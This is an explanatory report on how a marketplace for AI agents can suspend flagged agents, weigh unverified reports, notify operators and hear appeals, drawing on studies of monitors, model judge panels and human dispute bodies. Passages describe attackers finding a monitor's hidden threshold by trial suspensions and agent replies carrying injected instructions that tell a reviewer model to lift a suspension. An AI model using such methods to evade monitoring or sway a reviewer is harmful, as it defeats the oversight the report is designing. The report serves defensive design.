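How much an unverified report should count depends on how often honest agents are reported. If 20% of bad agents and 1% of honest agents are reported, a report raises the probability that an agent is at fault from 1% to 17%, enough for a one-day suspension. But if rivals start sending reports about 10% of honest agents, the same report raises it to only 2%, too low for a suspension. Since anyone can easily send more reports, a host cannot rely on last month's rate. As with complaints from peers, it should use an unverified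 report only to decide what to investigate.

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* takes a similar approach. It requires a source that its staff can retrieve and a sentence confirming what happened, and leaves anything it cannot verify out of its count. According to Axios, the SAFE proposal would take reports from member organisations, which avoids some of the problem because the source of each report would be known. A marketplace host can accept anonymous tips and still check any signed messages attached to them.

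### Tracing, counting and testing

To find out whether someone induced an agent to misbehave, the host has to trace the act back to the instruction that caused it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools for investigators. In tests by Laws and colleagues, signing and checking messages took negligible time compared with running the models, and an audit by the language model took about three seconds. Confidentiality is a bigger problem than speed, because their system sends the full record to every later agent in the chain, which could reveal an operator's customers or prices to a competitor. A host could limit this by giving the full record only to an independent auditor.

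Counting accusers by operator instead of by account makes coordinated accusation harder. Suppose each independent accusation triples the odds of fault. Ten of them would raise the probability from 1% to 99.8%. If all ten accusers belong to one operator, the host should count them once, which gives 3%, or 21% if they belong to three unrelated operators. The host must verify who runs each agent, which takes work and shuts out operators who want to stay anonymous. A determined attacker can still register several companies, and the host will undercount reports from a large operator whose agents have independently seen the same fraud.

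A host can check whether an agent was trapped by trying to reproduce its behaviour. If the agent made a forbidden payment after a message from its accuser, the host can send the same message to several comparable agents that nobody has accused. If most of them also pay, the message is the main problem, and the accused agent needs repair more than a penalty. If only the accused agent pays, the case against it is stronger. These tests take time and need a safe copy of the environment, so they suit a decision on exclusion better than an urgent suspension.

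### Penalties for false reports

A host can also fine operators whose agents make false reports. Suppose a rival gains $100 by getting a competitor suspended for a day, and the host later catches half of such lies. A fine above $200 makes lying unprofitable on average, so the host sets it at $300.

One objection to fines is that they will also deter true reports, because an honest witness usually has little to gain from reporting. Suppose removing a bad agent is worth $5 to the witness's operator, and the host upholds 80% of honest reports. Reporting is then worth $4 on average before any fine. If the host charges $300 for every report it rejects, the expected fine is 20% of $300, or $60, so a sensible operator will tell its agents not to report.

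The objection is much weaker if the host fines only reports it can show were fabricated. If it wrongly judges 1% of honest reports to be fabricated, the expected fine for an honest report is $3, and reporting is still worthwhile. At 2%, the expected fine is $6, and the honest operator is better off not reporting. The host therefore needs a very high standard of proof for fabrication, and must not treat a failure to prove an accusation as proof that the accuser lied. In the dispute over an invalid signature, for instance, it has no grounds to fine either side.

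Paying for successful reports would encourage honest witnesses, but it would also give dishonest ones another reason to invent or provoke a fault. A mild penalty for bad reports is to give an operator's later reports less weight after it has made several bad ones, which does little harm to an honest operator if the host is mistaken. GroupGuard's response is far harsher because it permanently silences agents it classifies as malicious accusers, some of which are honest.

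The host should fine an operator for a false report only if the report is signed with the key of that operator's agent. Otherwise, an attacker could send a false report in an honest agent's name and get its operator fined. Wei and Heim, who study the design of AI incident reporting, list reporter anonymity among the choices in designing a reporting system. A marketplace can accept both anonymous and signed reports. Anonymous witnesses risk no fine, but their reports can only start an investigation. Signed reports can count as evidence, because the host knows which operator to hold responsible for a lie.

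## Suspending an agent and hearing its answer

To suspend an agent, the host has to give its software an exact instruction, such as "reject every payment signed with this key." "Stop the agent" is too vague, because an agent may run as several copies or share its key with other agents.

### What counts as one agent

Suppose an operator runs 30 copies of a purchasing agent in the marketplace, and the monitor flags one of them for odd payments. The host could suspend only that running copy (the instance), the credential it used, every agent that runs on the same model version, or everything the operator runs.

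*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two ways of identifying an agent. "Thin" identification ties an act to the person or company behind it, while "thick" identification finds the boundaries of the agent itself, meaning the set of AI processes that pursue the same goals. These boundaries are hard to find because agents can start many helpers, work with other companies' models and copy themselves. An instance may last only a few minutes, and a longer-lived agent may change gradually as its provider updates the model and its operator edits the instructions. Observers also see only behaviour, not goals, and two instances may act alike for different reasons.

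Arbel and colleagues give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either one succeeds, punishing only one of them will not deter them either, and the law should treat them as a single agent. Copies of an AI agent could fit either description.

A suspension is meant to stop harm rather than to punish, so the host can ask an easier question: what do the copies share that could have caused the behaviour? If a poisoned web page caused the payments, the dangerous copies are those that read the page or share a memory with one that did. If a faulty model update caused them, agents from many operators may be affected. Each choice has its own errors:

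| What the host suspends | Honest agents it can catch | Agents at fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | few, if the host has the right instance | other copies with the same fault, or a fresh copy |
| A credential | other agents that use the same key | the same agent with a second key |
| A model version | other operators' agents on that version | agents whose fault lies in their instructions or memory |
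| Everything an operator runs | the operator's unrelated agents | accomplices, or the same owner under another name |

The costs also differ. Each copy earns $240 a day, so suspending all 30 costs an honest operator $7,200 a day. If 3,000 agents in the marketplace use the same model version, suspending that version costs up to $720,000 a day. At the 4.8% threshold for a one-day suspension, suspending the version makes sense only if the host expects at least 143 of the 3,000 to be at fault. For most flags, the host should therefore start by suspending the instance and its credential, and widen the suspension if other copies behave the same way.

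Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal unit called the "A-corp", a company that AIs run and identifiable people own. Its acts would count in law only if they carried its digital certificate. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs in charge of an A-corp to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since others might waste its money. A marketplace could borrow part of this idea by letting operators register unrelated agents under separate accounts, each with a verified owner. Suspending one account would then leave the others active, although a dishonest operator could use separate accounts to limit its losses.

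### Agents that have already read the bad output

Stopping the right agent may come too late if others are already acting on what it sent them. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, built a system that records which agents read which outputs. After an alert, it follows the faulty output forward and restricts only what that output has reached. They compared this with the controls in A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, in 42 runs of shared jobs in which one agent produced faulty content:

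| Response to the alert | Runs with no contaminated action afterwards | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent (A2A) | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel every agent (A2A) | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Pause everything the faulty output reached (Airlock) | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Block only the paths to protected actions (Airlock) | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had read its output before the alert. Cancelling queued actions would not have helped much either. In a set of late alerts, the system could still prevent 76 harmful actions, but it had issued only one of them. The other 75 would have come from work that had not yet run.

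These results assume correct alerts, because Zhan and colleagues planted the faults and then triggered the alerts themselves. If a flag is false, all the work the system holds back is legitimate, and tracing the agent's messages also harms its trading partners. Airlock also requires every message and action to pass through its software. A marketplace host can trace messages and payments within the marketplace, but not what agents tell each other elsewhere.

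### How much access to take away

A host can limit how often an agent acts, remove some of its tools, leave it with read-only access or isolate it completely. If p is the probability that the agent is at fault, h the daily loss to an honest operator and l the daily harm that a bad agent can still do, the expected harm of a measure is

(1 − p)h + pl

The table uses the same units as before. A day lost by an honest agent counts as 1, and a day of unrestricted access for a bad agent counts as 20. The values for the partial measures are invented.

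| Measure | h | l | Expected harm after one flag (p = 31%) | After two independent flags (p = 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 0 | 20 | 6.20 | 19.00 |
| One tenth of the usual trades | 0.9 | 2 | 1.24 | 1.95 |
| No payments to new accounts | 0.2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| Read-only access | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Full isolation | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

After one flag, the best measure is to block payments to new accounts, and after two it is full isolation. The advantage of blocking only these payments depends on the host knowing how the agent would do harm. If a bad agent could still do 2 units of harm in other ways, read-only access or isolation would be better even after one flag.

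Zhan and colleagues found a similar benefit from narrow restrictions in a real smart home. They planted a false booking in a calendar that AI agents used to control lamps and post announcements. Both versions of Airlock stopped every wrong command after the alert. With the version that paused all affected agents, the household's assistant could not answer any of six questions about the day's schedule. With the version that removed only the ability to control devices and post announcements, it correctly answered all but the question about the room with the false booking.

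Several proposals favour partial measures. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) separates sanctions on an agent's capabilities, such as the loss of shared memory or certain tools, from sanctions on its participation, and suggests harsher sanctions for repeated or more certain violations. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) argues that websites should limit agents' request rates by default and block only malicious behaviour. That proposal concerns agents in general, though, and a host has more reason to be cautious with a flagged agent. Little experimental evidence shows which partial measures work. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), for example, tested only complete removal and left throttling and temporary suspension to future work.

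A restriction should work even if the agent ignores the message behind it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) includes one study that simulated a society of AI agents. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. The median time between a sanction and the sanctioned agent's next crime was one hour of game time. A warning may still be useful if it reaches an operator who can change the agent's instructions.

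### A ladder of sanctions

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) sets out a fuller scheme for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Sanctions rise from warnings to rate limits, suspended privileges and finally bans. The scheme treats poor content as less serious than coordinated manipulation or abuse of the system.

Many agents are stateless (they keep no memory between tasks), so an agent may not know that it was sanctioned an hour earlier. Johnson therefore has the system enforce every restriction and let agents and operators look up their current status. The system notifies operators only at the higher levels. A marketplace should notify them at the first restriction, since a stateless agent will not pass on the warning.

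Johnson treats broken agents separately. Random errors, such as duplicate or badly formatted submissions, suggest a malfunction, while a consistent bias related to the quality of the content suggests bad intent. A broken agent goes into quarantine, where its votes carry less weight and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue. Quarantine doesn't count towards a ban, and an operator can request it by reporting a fault. If nobody repairs the agent in time, it moves to the ordinary ladder. But the test for intent would misjudge some agents. A compromised agent may show a consistent bias even though its operator is innocent, and a hostile agent could add random errors to pass as broken.

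The ladder remains untested because no agent in Johnson's simulations ever accumulated enough violations for a sanction. Johnson ran 30 simulations in each of two scenarios, with 100 agents and 500 rounds per run. Switching sanctions off changed none of the results. Johnson reports a 3.3% false positive rate for sanctions in the milder scenario, but the rate is the same with sanctions switched off, so it cannot describe penalties that agents actually received. Johnson also says the handling of broken agents still needs validation.

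### A right of reply between computers

Distributed computing offers a tested procedure for hearing a suspect before removing it. Das, Gupta and Motivala (2002), in *SWIM*, designed a protocol that lets a group of computers keep track of which members are still running. Before they added a right of reply, a member that failed a single round of checks lost its place immediately, even if it was healthy and only slow for a moment. The full protocol works as follows:

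1. At regular intervals, each member sends another a short message, called a ping, and waits for a reply.
2. If no reply comes, it has a few other members ping the silent one and forward any answer. This guards against a bad connection between just two members.
3. If there is still no answer, it marks the silent member as "suspect" and spreads the news. The suspect stays on the membership list, and others continue to ping it.
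4. A suspect that learns of the accusation can spread an "alive" message to clear itself.
5. If the time limit passes without such a message, a member that still holds the suspicion declares the suspect failed, and everyone removes it.

Old accusations could still circulate after a suspect had answered them. To prevent this, each message carries a number that only the suspect can raise. The suspect answers with a higher number, which overrides the accusation, and any new accusation must use that number. A marketplace could number its notices the same way, so that a peer cannot revive a complaint the operator has already answered.

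Das and colleagues tested the protocol by discarding 10% of messages while 17 processes tried to join a group. With the suspicion step, which gives processes a right of reply, the group settled at 12 members, still five short. Two simpler versions that lacked the step settled at 2 and 4.

### How Lifeguard reduced false alarms

SWIM still removed healthy members when others were slow to process their answers. Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017), in *Lifeguard*, made three changes at the software company HashiCorp:

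- **The accuser checks itself.** A member that misses several expected replies treats this as a sign that it may be slow, and waits up to nine times as long before suspecting anyone.
- **The time limit depends on the number of accusers.** A suspect has longest to answer when only one member accuses it.
- **The suspect hears early.** Any member that pings a suspect tells it about the accusation, instead of leaving the news to arrive by chance.

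The time limit is

max(Min, Max − (Max − Min) × log(C + 1) / log(K + 1))

where C is the number of further independent accusers and K, normally 3, is the number needed to reach the minimum. In a group of 128 with the most cautious settings tested, a suspect has about 63 seconds to answer one accuser, 37 seconds with two, 21 with three and 11 with four.

Dadgar and colleagues repeatedly paused up to 32 of 128 members and counted how often the group declared a working member failed. This happened 339,002 times across the tests with SWIM and 5,193 times with Lifeguard, over 98% fewer. The median time to detect a real failure stayed at about 12.4 seconds, although the slowest detections took a second or two longer with Lifeguard. Paused members raised over 99% of SWIM's false alarms. Notifying suspected members early was enough on its own to reduce the false alarms that healthy members raised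 about other healthy members from 1,326 to 591.

A marketplace host should also check the monitor that flagged the agent. If the monitor normally flags 288 agents and suddenly flags 2,000, a bad update may be the cause. The host can test this by running the monitor on agents that the host has already cleared.

The comparison has limits. Answering a ping proves that a computer is running, but answering an accusation of fraud does little to show that an agent is innocent. Silence is also weaker evidence in a marketplace, where the operator may be asleep or the notice may have gone to an old address. SWIM and Lifeguard deal with failures and delays, not lies. If a marketplace gave agents less time to answer as more accusers came forward, a group of rivals could use the rule to deny their target a reply.

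### What the notice should contain

An operator can answer only an accusation that is specific enough to check. For the agent that sent 40 equal payments to new accounts, the notice might read:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Act alleged | 40 payments without a matching order, 14:00–15:00 UTC, 3 November |
| Rule | every payment must match an order |
| Evidence | the payment numbers and the host's record of open orders |
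| Measure | no payments to new accounts; all other access continues |
| Expiry | 15:00 UTC, 6 November, unless the host renews it |
| How to answer | send invoices or signed instructions through the operator's account page |

The full notice should go to the operator through a separate channel, because a detailed notice sent to a compromised agent would also inform the attacker. The agent needs only a short status message, so that it stops attempting payments that will fail.

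Trading partners need to know that orders may be late, but not what the host suspects. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for status messages. An agent's status can be "normal", "sandboxed" (working with reduced permissions), "quarantined", "policy-violation" or "under-review". A status set by an operator or a safety monitor overrides what the agent reports about itself, and the record shows who set it. The message gives the reason for the status as a short code, which must not contain sensitive data. For stateless agents, the paper recommends that a lasting part of the system, such as the hosting platform, report the status under the agent's permanent name. The format is a first draft, not an agreed standard. A host that used it should choose "under-review" for an agent that has only been flagged, because "policy-violation" would tell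 partners that the agent had broken a rule.

### What the notice should leave out

A detailed notice could help a dishonest operator avoid the next flag. The host can reduce this risk by describing what the agent did but not how the monitor detected it. The operator should already have records of its own agent's payments, so listing those payments reveals little. The host should withhold the monitor's instructions and scores, the names of agents that reported the conduct, and any test agents it has planted.

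Keeping a simple limit secret protects it only briefly, because attackers can work it out from which agents are suspended. Suppose the monitor flags any agent that makes more than a certain number of equal payments in an hour, and the limit is between 1 and 1,024. An attacker with disposable agents can try 512 payments, then 256 or 768 depending on whether the host suspends the agent, and find the exact limit in about ten attempts. Varying the limit at random or requiring a deposit for each new agent makes this harder.

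Withholding too much defeats the purpose of the notice, because an operator told only that its agent "scored 0.93 for risk" cannot answer. If the host cannot describe any conduct without exposing its monitor, it may still have grounds for a brief suspension, but it should find evidence it can disclose before renewing the suspension.

### Why the reply is untrusted input

An agent's reply may contain an attacker's instructions, such as a line telling the reviewer that the case is closed and payments should resume. A human reviewer would probably ignore such instructions, but a language model might obey them. Johnson warns that hostile text in a submission can sway the agents reviewing it, and suggests fixed templates and input filters as partial defences.

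A safer design also gives the model that reads the reply no tools and no power to lift the suspension. The model can fill in a form with the operator's explanation and the invoice numbers, and ordinary software then checks the numbers against the marketplace's records. A person or a separate program decides based on the form and the results of that check. Replies from the operator need the same treatment, since operators can also lie and may paste in text that their agents wrote.

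### Suspensions that expire

A suspension should lapse on a set date unless the host renews it and gives reasons. Otherwise, the host can exclude an agent by never reviewing its case. The 4.8% threshold for a one-day suspension doesn't prevent this, because a flag that is 31% likely to be right still exceeds it every day. After 40 days, an honest operator would have lost as much as from exclusion, which requires a 67% probability of fault. Each renewal should therefore require new evidence, such as a signed record or an explanation that turned out to be false.

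The case against letting suspensions expire automatically is that a misaligned agent will be just as misaligned three days later. An attacker could also wait for the suspension to end, or provoke so many flags that reviewers never reach its case. In the systems described above, time limits work against the suspect. SWIM removes a member that stays silent, and Johnson moves an unrepaired agent towards a ban. Airlock releases its temporary holds only after confirming that doing so is safe. When Zhan and colleagues overloaded it in 22 runs, it released no holds early.

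Suppose the marketplace suspends all 288 flagged agents at once, and one reviewer handles eight cases a day. If suspensions lapse after three days, 264 agents return without a review, about 82 of them at fault. With full access, those 82 would do about $400,000 of harm a day. Under the supervision described earlier, they would do about $400,000 of harm in total, at 20 units each, before someone stops them. Keeping all 264 suspended until the reviewer reaches them would cost the honest operators among them about $740,000 in extra lost sales. On these figures, returning agents under supervision after three days is better than suspending them until review, but returning them with full access becomes worse than suspending them within two days.

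Both losses are avoidable. At $50 a case, reviewing all 288 agents costs $14,400 whether one reviewer takes 36 days or twelve reviewers take three. Without an expiry date, the host has little reason to hire the other eleven, because the operators bear the losses from the delay.

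## Hearing an appeal

When an operator responds to a suspension notice, the host that sent it usually judges the response. An appeal goes to someone else, although a badly chosen reviewer may just repeat the original mistake.

### Who may appeal

The operator should always be able to appeal, because it bears the loss and holds the agent's instructions and logs. The appeal form must not require a credential that the host has suspended. Anthropic asks banned users of its chatbot, Claude, to log in with the banned account to reach the form, which works only because they can still log in. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, sets out the general principle that people who lose an account should still be able to read the reasons and appeal.

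An agent may learn of its removal hours before its operator does. The host can let the agent file a short notice that keeps the filing deadline from passing. It can then ask the operator to confirm the appeal through a separate channel, in case an attacker controls the agent.

Peer agents, such as a trading partner with a half-finished contract, may have useful evidence. But if any peer could appeal, a bad agent's accomplices could file dozens of appeals for it. The host can accept evidence from peers and still require the operator's consent to an appeal.

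Peers may also want to challenge a decision to leave an agent connected. The EU's Digital Services Act allows similar challenges when social media platforms leave posts up. Three civil society groups took complaints about hateful posts to Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that hears disputes between users and platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the Centre disagreed with the platforms in 68% of the more than 1,000 cases where it could see the post. The groups used the results to show patterns, such as hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed.

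Appeals Centre Europe does not take disputes about hacked accounts. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) reports that Hungary's dispute body rejected appeals over accounts that platforms had suspended after a hack, because it found no separate decision to review. A marketplace that copied these exclusions would turn away the operators of compromised agents, who are often blameless.

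### Why a second model may correct little

The cheapest reviewer is another language model. If half of the 288 flagged agents appeal, and honest and bad ones are equally likely to do so, the reviewer hears 99 honest agents and 45 bad ones. Suppose it wrongly clears five of the bad ones, about the same share that the monitor misses. The number of honest agents it clears depends on how often it repeats the monitor's false flags:

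| False flags the reviewer repeats | Honest agents cleared, of 99 | Bad agents cleared, of 45 | Appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 97 | 5 | 71% |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 38% |
| 90% | 10 | 5 | 10% |

A host that sends the appeal to the monitor's own model, with the same transcript, probably gets results close to the last row, and such a review can do more harm than good. If cleared agents return under supervision, the five bad ones do about $24,000 of harm before someone stops them. The 97 honest agents in the first row earn that much in about a day, but the ten in the last row need ten days. If their suspensions would have lapsed after three days anyway, the host would have done better to hear no appeals.

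A panel of models helps less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test used 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The models tended to fail on the same pairs, with an average correlation φ of 0.39 between any two models' errors. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly

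k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding similar models could never raise it above 1/φ, about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine panel members were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and 94%.

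These were judgements on which people often disagree, so the exact figures will not apply to appeals. Earlier research also found that mixed panels beat the average single judge, so a host that doesn't know which model is best may still gain from a panel. But it should not treat a unanimous verdict as almost certainly correct.

### Human reviewers and outside bodies

A human reviewer makes different mistakes from a model but may trust the monitor's score too much, so the host can hide the score until the reviewer has reached a view. The reviewer, like a second monitor, also needs information that the first monitor lacked, such as the operator's invoices.

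An outside body has no reason to defend the host's decision, but it depends on the host for evidence. By the end of March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe had received more than 5,000 account suspension disputes within its jurisdiction, but platforms had supplied the content it needed in fewer than 150 of them. When a platform sends nothing for 30 days, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default, without reviewing what the user posted. These defaults made up 72% of all its decisions in the year to March.

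Platforms also don't have to follow a dispute body's decisions. Eder and colleagues, two of whom work for User Rights, a German dispute body, report that cases ended in line with its decisions almost 90% of the time at TikTok and about 13% of the time on Meta's platforms. A marketplace can avoid both problems by promising, in its contract with operators, to hand over the case file within a few days and to accept the decision.

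### Starting afresh or looking for clear error

A reviewer who starts afresh weighs all the evidence and applies the standard of proof again. One who looks only for clear error upholds the first decision if a reasonable person could have made it. Suppose the host estimated a 70% probability that an agent was at fault, just above the 67% threshold, and excluded it. The operator then produces invoices that lower the probability to 50%. A fresh review would overturn the exclusion, but a review for clear error might uphold it, because 70% was a reasonable estimate from the evidence the host had.

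Appeal courts defer to trial judges partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses. A monitor has no such advantage over a reviewer, so the first appeal against an automated decision should consider the case afresh. Reviewing only for clear error makes more sense in a second appeal, after a person has already weighed the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe judges the content for itself but asks whether the platform followed its own policies, interpreted with human rights in mind. A similar approach would suit a marketplace. The reviewer would decide what the agent did, and an operator who thinks the rule is wrong would raise that with whoever writes the rules.

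### Deadlines

Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a dispute, and the DSA allows outside bodies up to 90 days. An honest operator in the marketplace would lose $15,600 in 65 days of full suspension, and could have had a replacement working after 40 days, so an appeal that slow is worth little to the operator. Deciding suspension appeals within three days and exclusion appeals within ten would be more useful.

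### How many reviewer hours it takes

If half of the 288 flagged agents appeal and each appeal takes 30 minutes, the host needs 144 × 0.5 = 72 reviewer hours for each round of flags, or nine working days for one person. At $50 an hour, the reviews cost $3,600, which is small compared with the operators' losses. But a host that runs a round every week needs almost two full-time reviewers.

Triage by severity reduces the hours and leaves more time for the worst cases. Suppose 96 of the appeals concern a block on payments to new accounts, 36 a full suspension and 12 an exclusion. For the payment blocks, software can match invoices to orders, and a person can check the result in five minutes. The exclusions get two hours each:

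| Appeal against | Appeals | Hours at 30 minutes each | Hours with triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment block | 96 | 48 | 8 |
| Full suspension | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 144 | 72 | 50 |

Triage saves 22 hours here even though each exclusion gets four times as much time as before. If the host kept exclusions at 30 minutes each, triage would save 40 hours.

Hearing the gravest cases first can raise the total loss. A payment block costs an honest operator about $48 a day, and a full suspension costs $240. In one hour, a reviewer can end 12 payment blocks, which saves $576 a day if the operators are honest, or two suspensions, which saves $480. An exclusion case takes two hours, so each hour spent on it saves the equivalent of only $120 a day. A single reviewer should therefore spend the first day on the payment blocks. One weakness of this triage is that the host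 decides which cases count as minor. Giving a random sample of the five-minute cases a full hearing would show how many mistakes the short review misses.

Some appeals don't need a reviewer. At User Rights, platforms corrected 36% of completed cases themselves after reading the user's explanation, although the share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. If the marketplace host resolved 36% of its 144 appeals this way before triage, about 52 would never reach a reviewer. The host can also check whether several flags share a cause. On 5 June 2026, less than three hours after the incident began, OpenAI restored access to users it had wrongly suspended, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). When one bad monitor update causes 60 false flags, the host should find the update and clear all 60 agents, including those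 whose operators never appealed.

### How often appeals succeed

No host publishes figures for AI agents, so the nearest comparison is with people's accounts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals. The share was about 3% in each half of 2025, according to figures the company published at the time (Anthropic, 2025; Anthropic, 2026).

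Reversals are more common on large platforms in the EU. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them. For the second half of 2025, Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the platforms' own reports and found a reversal rate of 39%, ranging from 10% at YouTube to 94% at the online shop SHEIN. Automattic, which owns the smaller platform Tumblr, approved 42% of Tumblr users' appeals in the same half-year.

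| Reviewer | Period | Appeals | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, bans | January–June 2026 | 398,000 filed | 11% |
| Large platforms in the EU, from Maynard | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million decided | 39% |
| Tumblr, from Automattic | July–December 2025 | 8,288 filed | 42% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all disputes with content | April 2025–March 2026 | 2,907 decided | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, account suspensions with content | April 2025–March 2026 | under 150 decided | 35% |

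The account suspensions in the last row are the closest to removing an agent, but the sample is small and depends on which files the platforms chose to send.

Small differences in counting can change these rates substantially. If Appeals Centre Europe counted its default decisions as reversals, its reversal rate would rise from 59% to 88%. Defaults may help explain why outside bodies ruled against platforms in 85.5% of the disputes in Maynard's data. At Tumblr, 10% of appeals were duplicates, and excluding them raises the success rate from 42% to 47%. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company records some warnings as suspensions. It also cautions against comparing services directly.

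### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Operators who appeal are not a random sample of those whose agents were removed, so the share of appeals that succeed can differ widely from the share of flags that are false. In the marketplace, 198 of the 288 flagged agents are honest, so 69% of the flags are false. Suppose a perfect reviewer hears every appeal. If every bad operator appeals but only a quarter of the honest ones do, about 50 of 140 appeals succeed, or 36%. With the same monitor, if two thirds of the honest operators appeal and a tenth of the bad ones do, 132 of 141 appeals succeed, or 94%.

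The outcome of an appeal also depends on the reviewer. In the earlier table, the same flags and the same appellants produced success rates of 71%, 38% and 10% with different reviewers. A host with a 10% reversal rate might think its monitor was excellent when the reviewer was repeating the monitor's mistakes.

Outsiders can infer little from Anthropic's figures about how many bans were mistaken. The 42,000 reversals equal 0.4% of the bans in that half-year. If the reversals were correct and concerned those bans, at least 0.4% of the bans were mistaken. If the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned, the figure would be about 11%. But the number of people who appealed was only about 3.5% of the number banned, and those who didn't appeal could have been spammers who didn't care or honest users who gave up. The rise in the reversal rate from 3% to 11% could likewise mean more mistaken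 bans or more generous reviewers. Settling the question would require reviewing a random sample of all bans.

### When software decides the appeal

Meta's account bans show how an automated appeal can fail. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion for fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, drawing on *New York Times* reporting). More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals.

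Another user, Athenia Rodney, had run a Juneteenth group for 17 years when she lost its accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts. She sent identity documents and complained to a US regulator, but made no progress until the *Times* intervened. In September, a Toronto woman said that after Meta closed her accounts, she could reach only AI chatbots (CP24's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026)).

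Meta disputes the general charge. A spokesman said that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the *Times* asked about. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. This is hard to reconcile with what the users reported, but their cases may be unusual, or a person may have approved a rejection that looked automatic. The 13% figure, even if right, concerns only the first decision. An appeal needs a reviewer whose mistakes differ from those of the tool that imposed the ban.

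The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments for its June 2026 decision, many of them from people who thought no human had looked at their appeal. It upheld Meta's ban on an account that had posted threats against a journalist, but it had no statement from the account holder because Meta had referred the case itself. The Board wants platforms to let users give written reasons and to prioritise human review in edge cases. A marketplace that lets software reject appeals could at least tell operators when software has rejected theirs and offer a human hearing to anyone facing exclusion.

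Agoragentic, a marketplace where AI agents buy services, publishes its rules for automated decisions. Once a listing collects enough community flags, a model scores it, and a low enough score can suspend the listing automatically. Payment disputes get more protection. An administrator can ask Anthropic's Claude for an advisory opinion, but only fixed rules or a human administrator's order can refund the buyer or pay the seller. A seller can ask support staff to review a decision, but Agoragentic does not guarantee a human appeal or a deadline unless a contract requires it.

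The seller therefore has more protection in a dispute over one payment than against a suspension that stops all sales of a service. The evidence is also one-sided. Claude sees the buyer's description of the problem, the price, whether the service returned a response, and some payment and purchase history. It does not automatically see the response itself, and the published list of inputs includes no statement from the seller. These limits protect private data and keep out some manipulative text, but they make it hard to tell a poor service from an unreasonable buyer.

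### Mass filing

An attacker can file appeals in bulk to exhaust the reviewers. A thousand appeals at 30 minutes each would take 500 hours and cost the host $25,000. A deposit of $25 per appeal, which the host refunds if the appeal succeeds, shifts that cost to the attacker. An honest operator with a 90% chance of winning would lose $2.50 on average. The host should let operators pay the deposit from a frozen balance, or the suspension could prevent them from appealing. Hungary's dispute body already charges a nominal filing fee.

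Platforms can also suspend people who repeatedly file baseless complaints. According to Maynard, they did so 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, and YouTube accounted for 1.5 million of these. A marketplace should be more cautious about suspending operators. If the monitor misreads an honest agent's payment format every day, the operator will appeal every day, and a reviewer that makes the same mistake will reject each appeal as baseless. It is safer to merge duplicate appeals and apply one ruling to all flags with the same cause.

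### Looking for a lenient reviewer

If a reviewer wrongly clears one bad agent in ten, and each hearing is independent, an operator who can appeal seven times for a bad agent has a 52% chance of winning at least once. If the reviewer is a language model, each new appeal may take seconds. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of model judges, found preferences linked to model family in all four families it tested, so the choice of models on a panel can change the result.

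An operator should get one appeal per removal, heard by a randomly assigned reviewer. The case should reopen only for evidence the operator could not have produced earlier. The host must follow the same rule. If it loses an appeal, it should not be able to flag the agent again on the same evidence in the hope of a harsher reviewer.

### Persuading a model judge

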